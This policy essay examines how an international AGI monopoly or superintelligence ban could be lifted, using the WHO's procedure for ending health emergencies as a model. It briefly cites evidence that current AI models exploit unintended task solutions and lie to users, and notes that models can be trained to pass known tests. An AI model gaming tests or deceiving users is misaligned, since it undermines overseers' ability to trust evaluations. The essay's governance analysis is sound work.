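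Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an international AGI project whose monopoly would be temporary from the start. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for the project, which is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), made the historical case for that model. Under the draft treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

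The draft treaty describes all this as an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, which would start the five-year period, but governments would negotiate the new arrangement. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States alone could block any change. The draft has no fallback if members fail to agree by the deadline.

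Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a related idea in which, once AI passed defined thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced AI work for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause. A month is very short for this, given that governments took more than three years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a threat to human survival. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations for everybody and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². This is strictly a halt, not a monopoly, but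 one possible condition for lifting it is a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution, so the halt could end in exclusive development.

Scher and colleagues' other conditions are a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Governments might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

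They also include a Director-General, but one with much less power than WHO's. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss him or her. The Director-General could change the computing limits immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Amending the agreement would require both countries' consent. The agreement would run indefinitely, with a conference reviewing it every three years.

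*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its summary presents 20 years as the time the first measures should be able to hold, not as an expiry date, and contains no procedure for lifting them. The plan also calls for humanity to develop a science of measuring intelligence after the first two phases have made the world stable.

In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter appeal, which tens of thousands of people have signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence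 until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for lifting the ban. The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

None of these proposals gives one official the power to end the restrictions. Those that assign the decision give it to governments.

### The WHO procedure applied to an AI monopoly

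Most parts of the WHO procedure have an obvious counterpart.

| WHO procedure for ending a PHEIC | Counterpart for an AI monopoly |
|---|---|
| The Director-General, whom the Assembly appoints | An official whom the treaty's member states appoint |
| An Emergency Committee of experts chosen for the event | A panel of experts in AI safety, security, economics and law, chosen for the review |
| Affected states present their views and may propose an end | Any member state may do so, and the excluded developers may give evidence |
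| The event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC | The dangers that justified exclusivity no longer do |
| The Director-General makes the final decision | The official certifies that exclusivity may end |
| WHO publishes the decision, the committee's views and its members' names | The official publishes the same, with the evidence on each condition |

Separating the advisers from the person who decides would be as useful for AI as it is for health. The advisers could concentrate on the evidence, and one named person would have to answer for the result.

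It is harder to identify a counterpart to the affected state for AI. In an outbreak, WHO can usually identify the countries where people are ill, and those countries have reason to want the emergency to end. A mistake about AI could affect every country, and the states with the most influence would also have money at stake. Under Forethought's plan, governments would own shares in the project and earn a return on them, so ending the monopoly would affect the income of the governments voting on it.

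Governments would probably not let an official have the final say over a technology they regard as decisive for their security. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) concludes that the political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible at present, and advises states to prepare for a crisis that could change this. It also finds that even in a crisis, responses fragment or stall if states contest the authority of those in charge.

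A more realistic arrangement would have the official certify that ending the monopoly was safe enough and governments then decide whether to end it. Governments could keep the monopoly after certification, but they could not end it without the certificate. This is closer to polio eradication, in which an independent commission certifies that a virus has gone and health authorities decide what to do about vaccination. The official would have less power than the Director-General of WHO, but enough to stop two governments from agreeing to reopen the race because both thought they could win it.

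### A binding ban instead of advice

A PHEIC brings recommendations that governments are free to ignore, and many have. An AI monopoly would be a ban, enforced through inspections, export controls and penalties. Scher and colleagues would let states, as a last resort, attack facilities that threatened to produce superintelligence.

A late ending would therefore do much more harm. When Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency, most countries had already lifted their restrictions, so any delay did little harm. But no company could lawfully resume large-scale AI training until the certificate was issued, and patients might wait longer for medicines that better AI could have helped to discover.

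The people in charge would also have different incentives. WHO loses little when a PHEIC ends, but an international AI project would have a large staff, a huge stock of scarce chips and possibly the most valuable technology in the world. Its managers would find reasons to continue, while the excluded companies, and any government that expected to win a renewed race, would press for an early end. The official would therefore need to work for a separate institution with its own budget and no role in running the project.

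A government or company that thinks the official decided wrongly should also be able to appeal. The IHR provide no court for such appeals, which is tolerable for advice but would be hard to defend for a worldwide ban.

Just as WHO can keep standing recommendations in force after a PHEIC, an AI treaty could end the monopoly but keep chip inspections, safety tests and licences for large training runs. Scher and colleagues already allow exceptions to their ban for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some of these exceptions could exceed the main computing limit. An official could replace one very large decision with several smaller ones by starting with such exceptions, then licensing a few outside developers and studying the results before going further.

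### What an official could not reverse

If WHO ends an emergency too soon, the Director-General can declare another, as Tedros did for mpox in 2024, fifteen months after ending the first one. People may die in the meantime, but the second declaration has the same force as the first.

An official who ended an AI monopoly too soon could not count on this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own hardware. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded their main limit by mid-2025, and concluded that it was not feasible to stop people from using the openly released ones. They would prohibit only large modifications to those models.

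Better algorithms would be equally difficult to withdraw. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If research resumed at that pace, a system that required 10²⁴ operations when the ban ended would need only 10²² about four years later. If governments then reimposed the old limit of 10²⁴, it would not cover that system, and they would have to inspect much smaller groups of chips, which many more people own.

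Some of the ending would still be reversible. If inspectors kept tracking the chips, governments could stop new large training runs within days. They could also withdraw licences from developers who had kept their models on their own servers. An official should therefore lift the restrictions on private, monitored training first and those on publishing weights and research last.

### No equivalent of a case count

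Emergency Committees can look at cases, deaths and the countries a disease has reached. These numbers are sometimes misleading, as they were for mpox in Congo in 2023, but everyone agrees on what they are meant to measure. AI safety has no such number. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training, so they chose to limit the amount of computing instead.

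A good safety record under the monopoly would not prove that ending it was safe either. The project might have avoided accidents because it was cautious and had no competitors, and both advantages would disappear when the monopoly ended. The official would have to predict how dozens of competing developers would behave, some of them careless, using evidence from one careful developer. Health officials made a similar prediction error when they withdrew the type 2 polio vaccine.

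Developers can also train a model to pass a known test, a problem that epidemiologists do not face when they count cases of a virus. Scher and colleagues point to evidence that current models exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A panel would need tests that the developers had not seen, and evidence about how a model works internally as well as how it behaves.

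Legal wording cannot make up for missing measurements. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) notes that even the criteria for a PHEIC are difficult to frame in purely legal terms. Public health has more than a century of statistics behind it.

### Finding independent experts

Many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them, and some hold shares worth far more than the speaker's fees that embarrassed WHO's influenza advisers. They might gain if the monopoly ended early, while those who joined the international project might gain if it continued. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, the project's scientists could not work on similar projects after leaving and would sign strict confidentiality agreements, so the people who knew most about whether its methods were safe would be the least free to discuss it. The plan calls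 for the project to check the researchers it recruits for conflicts of interest, but it includes no panel to judge the project itself.

Researchers who have built careers on warning about AI would also have strong prior views, even with no financial interest. Excluding everyone with a stake or a public position would leave a panel without enough knowledge.

WHO's present rules would be too weak, because they require it to publish committee members' names but not their financial interests. The official should publish each member's shareholdings, past employers and current funding before the panel meets. Members with money at stake in either outcome could testify and answer questions but not take part in the final judgement. The project should release its scientists from their confidentiality agreements for the panel's hearings, which could be private where the details would help someone build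 a dangerous system.

### How sure the official would need to be

A simple calculation shows how much doubt an official could accept. Let p be the chance that ending the monopoly now is unsafe, L the loss from ending it too early, and C the loss from waiting one more review period when ending it would have been safe.

Ending the monopoly now has an expected loss of p × L. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Ending is the better choice only if p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

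p < C / (C + L)

If ending too early would do twice as much harm as one unnecessary delay, then L = 2C and the limit is 1/3, so the official could end the monopoly with a 30% chance of being wrong. If ending too early would do 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1/100.

Now suppose a panel of 15 splits nine to six, as the mpox committee did in 2022, and the majority thinks ending the monopoly is safe. If the official gives every opinion equal weight, p is 6/15, or 40%. That is above both limits, so the official should wait despite the majority's view. With a limit of 1/3, the official could proceed over the objections of four members but not five. With a limit of 1/100, one objection would be enough to stop the official, because 1/15 is almost 7%.

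A vote count is a crude way to estimate a probability, however. Suppose the limit is 1% and the members vote nine to six in favour, with the nine each putting the risk at 0.5%. If the six opponents each put it at 2%, the average is 1.1% and the official should wait. If they each put it at 1.5%, the vote is the same but the average is 0.9%, and the official could proceed.

The official should therefore ask each member for a probability and the reasons behind it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends a team, separate from the staff who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. An average of such estimates is only a guide, because experts who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their forecasts against.

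The calculation also assumes that waiting one more period would avert the loss, because the panel would discover the danger or scientists would remove it. If waiting had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the limit for L = 99C would rise from 1% to about 9%. Secret AI projects could reduce that chance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

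Frequent reviews are also a safety measure, because an official who can soon look at the question again has little reason to take a chance. Suppose the 1% limit applies to reviews every three months, about as often as WHO's committees usually meet. If the panel met only every three years, like the conference in Scher and colleagues' draft, the loss from each delay would be about twelve times as large. The limit would then rise to about 11%, and an official might reasonably take a much larger risk.

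People would disagree most about L. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts think there is about a 10% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction. Someone who includes extinction in L will find almost no value of p low enough, while someone who doubts extinction is possible, or who fears a permanent monopoly more, will accept a much higher p. The formula cannot resolve this, but governments could agree on a limit when they signed the treaty, before they knew whether they would want p to fall above or below it.

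### Whether a deadlock should end the ban

Under the IHR, a PHEIC continues until the Director-General ends it, but temporary recommendations lapse unless renewed. An AI treaty would have to specify whether exclusive development continues or lapses if the panel, the official or the governments cannot agree.

If the ban lapsed unless renewed, any government with a veto could end it by refusing to renew it. In a council of the United States and China, either country could wait until it was ready to race and then let the ban expire. The loss from ending the ban too early might be very large, and disagreement among experts is a sign that p is not small. Continuing the ban on outside developers is therefore the safer default.

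The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty should not delay action against serious or irreversible harm, and it supports the same answer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces how the principle spread from environmental law to public health and argues that it is relevant to AI. But lawyers still dispute whether it is a general legal rule that binds states, so the treaty would have to state the default.

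Continuation would let either government keep the monopoly in place indefinitely by withholding its agreement, and whoever controlled the project could become very powerful in the meantime. Forethought cites the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship as a main reason for sharing control among several countries.

The treaty could reduce this danger by setting different defaults for the two parts of the monopoly. The ban on outsiders would continue until the official certified that it could end, but the project's permission to build more capable systems would lapse at each review unless the panel renewed it. A deadlock would then halt the most advanced work everywhere, which would give the project's managers and sponsors a strong reason to cooperate with the reviewers. The project could keep running its existing systems, so hospitals and laboratories that relied on them would not suffer.

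Such a halt would also help any secret project to catch up, so it would be safe only while inspections worked well. Somebody would also have to enforce the lapse. WHO has extended its polio and COVID-19 recommendations beyond the limit in the Regulations, and no one could stop it. Forethought's plan would give all the founding members access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. This would be more effective than a clause in a treaty if the switches worked and the members were willing to use them.

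### Why fixed criteria may suit this decision

Fixed criteria work poorly for the WHO because it has to deal with many diseases. An AI monopoly would be one arrangement with one purpose, so its drafters could write criteria for that case alone, before anyone knew which companies or countries would benefit from an early end.

Case-by-case judgement also works best when officials can correct their mistakes. WHO can reverse a poor decision about an outbreak within days, but the release of a powerful AI system may be permanent. Governments and investors with trillions of dollars at stake would also press the official hard to allow it. Published criteria would help an honest official justify refusing, and would make it easier to see when an official had given in to pressure.

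But the conditions in the proposals are too vague to serve as criteria. To apply "broad scientific consensus", someone would have to decide which scientists to ask, what to ask them and how many had to agree. The proposals' numbers also differ. Forethought's computing limit is a thousand times the limit that both Hausenloy and colleagues and Scher and colleagues chose, though the plans serve somewhat different purposes.

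Two laws on reporting AI incidents show what to avoid. Gomez and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, which the companies cannot readily detect in their own data. A Californian law sets clear thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but does not cover serious harm below them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's rules for banks, which combine several measurable thresholds, such as the share of customers affected and the length of a disruption.

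Gomez and colleagues also warn against treating a permanent condition as a trigger. AI will always cause some harm somewhere, so a rule that kept the monopoly until AI was harmless would never end it. The polio emergency has a similar problem, since the virus can always cross a border. They suggest monitoring harm against an agreed tolerance instead. An AI treaty could do this by setting a maximum acceptable risk and requiring the estimated risk to stay below it for several reviews in a row.

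A workable set of criteria might require the following:

- Independent testers have failed to make the project's most capable systems evade human control, in tests that its developers had not seen.
- At least nine-tenths of the panel put the chance of catastrophe below the agreed limit, at two consecutive reviews.
- Inspectors can account for nearly all large groups of AI chips.
- Outside developers have met the same security and testing standards as the project.

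Each of these criteria would need much more precise wording, and the first might be impossible to meet with present methods. Meeting them all should not end the monopoly automatically, because the drafters could have overlooked a danger. The official should be able to refuse a certificate even then and explain why, but not to grant one while any criterion remained unmet. The polio commission's test, in place since 1995, shows that fixed criteria can last for decades with occasional adjustments. If governments relaxed the AI criteria, the change should take effect only after the next review, so that nobody could rewrite the test to pass it.
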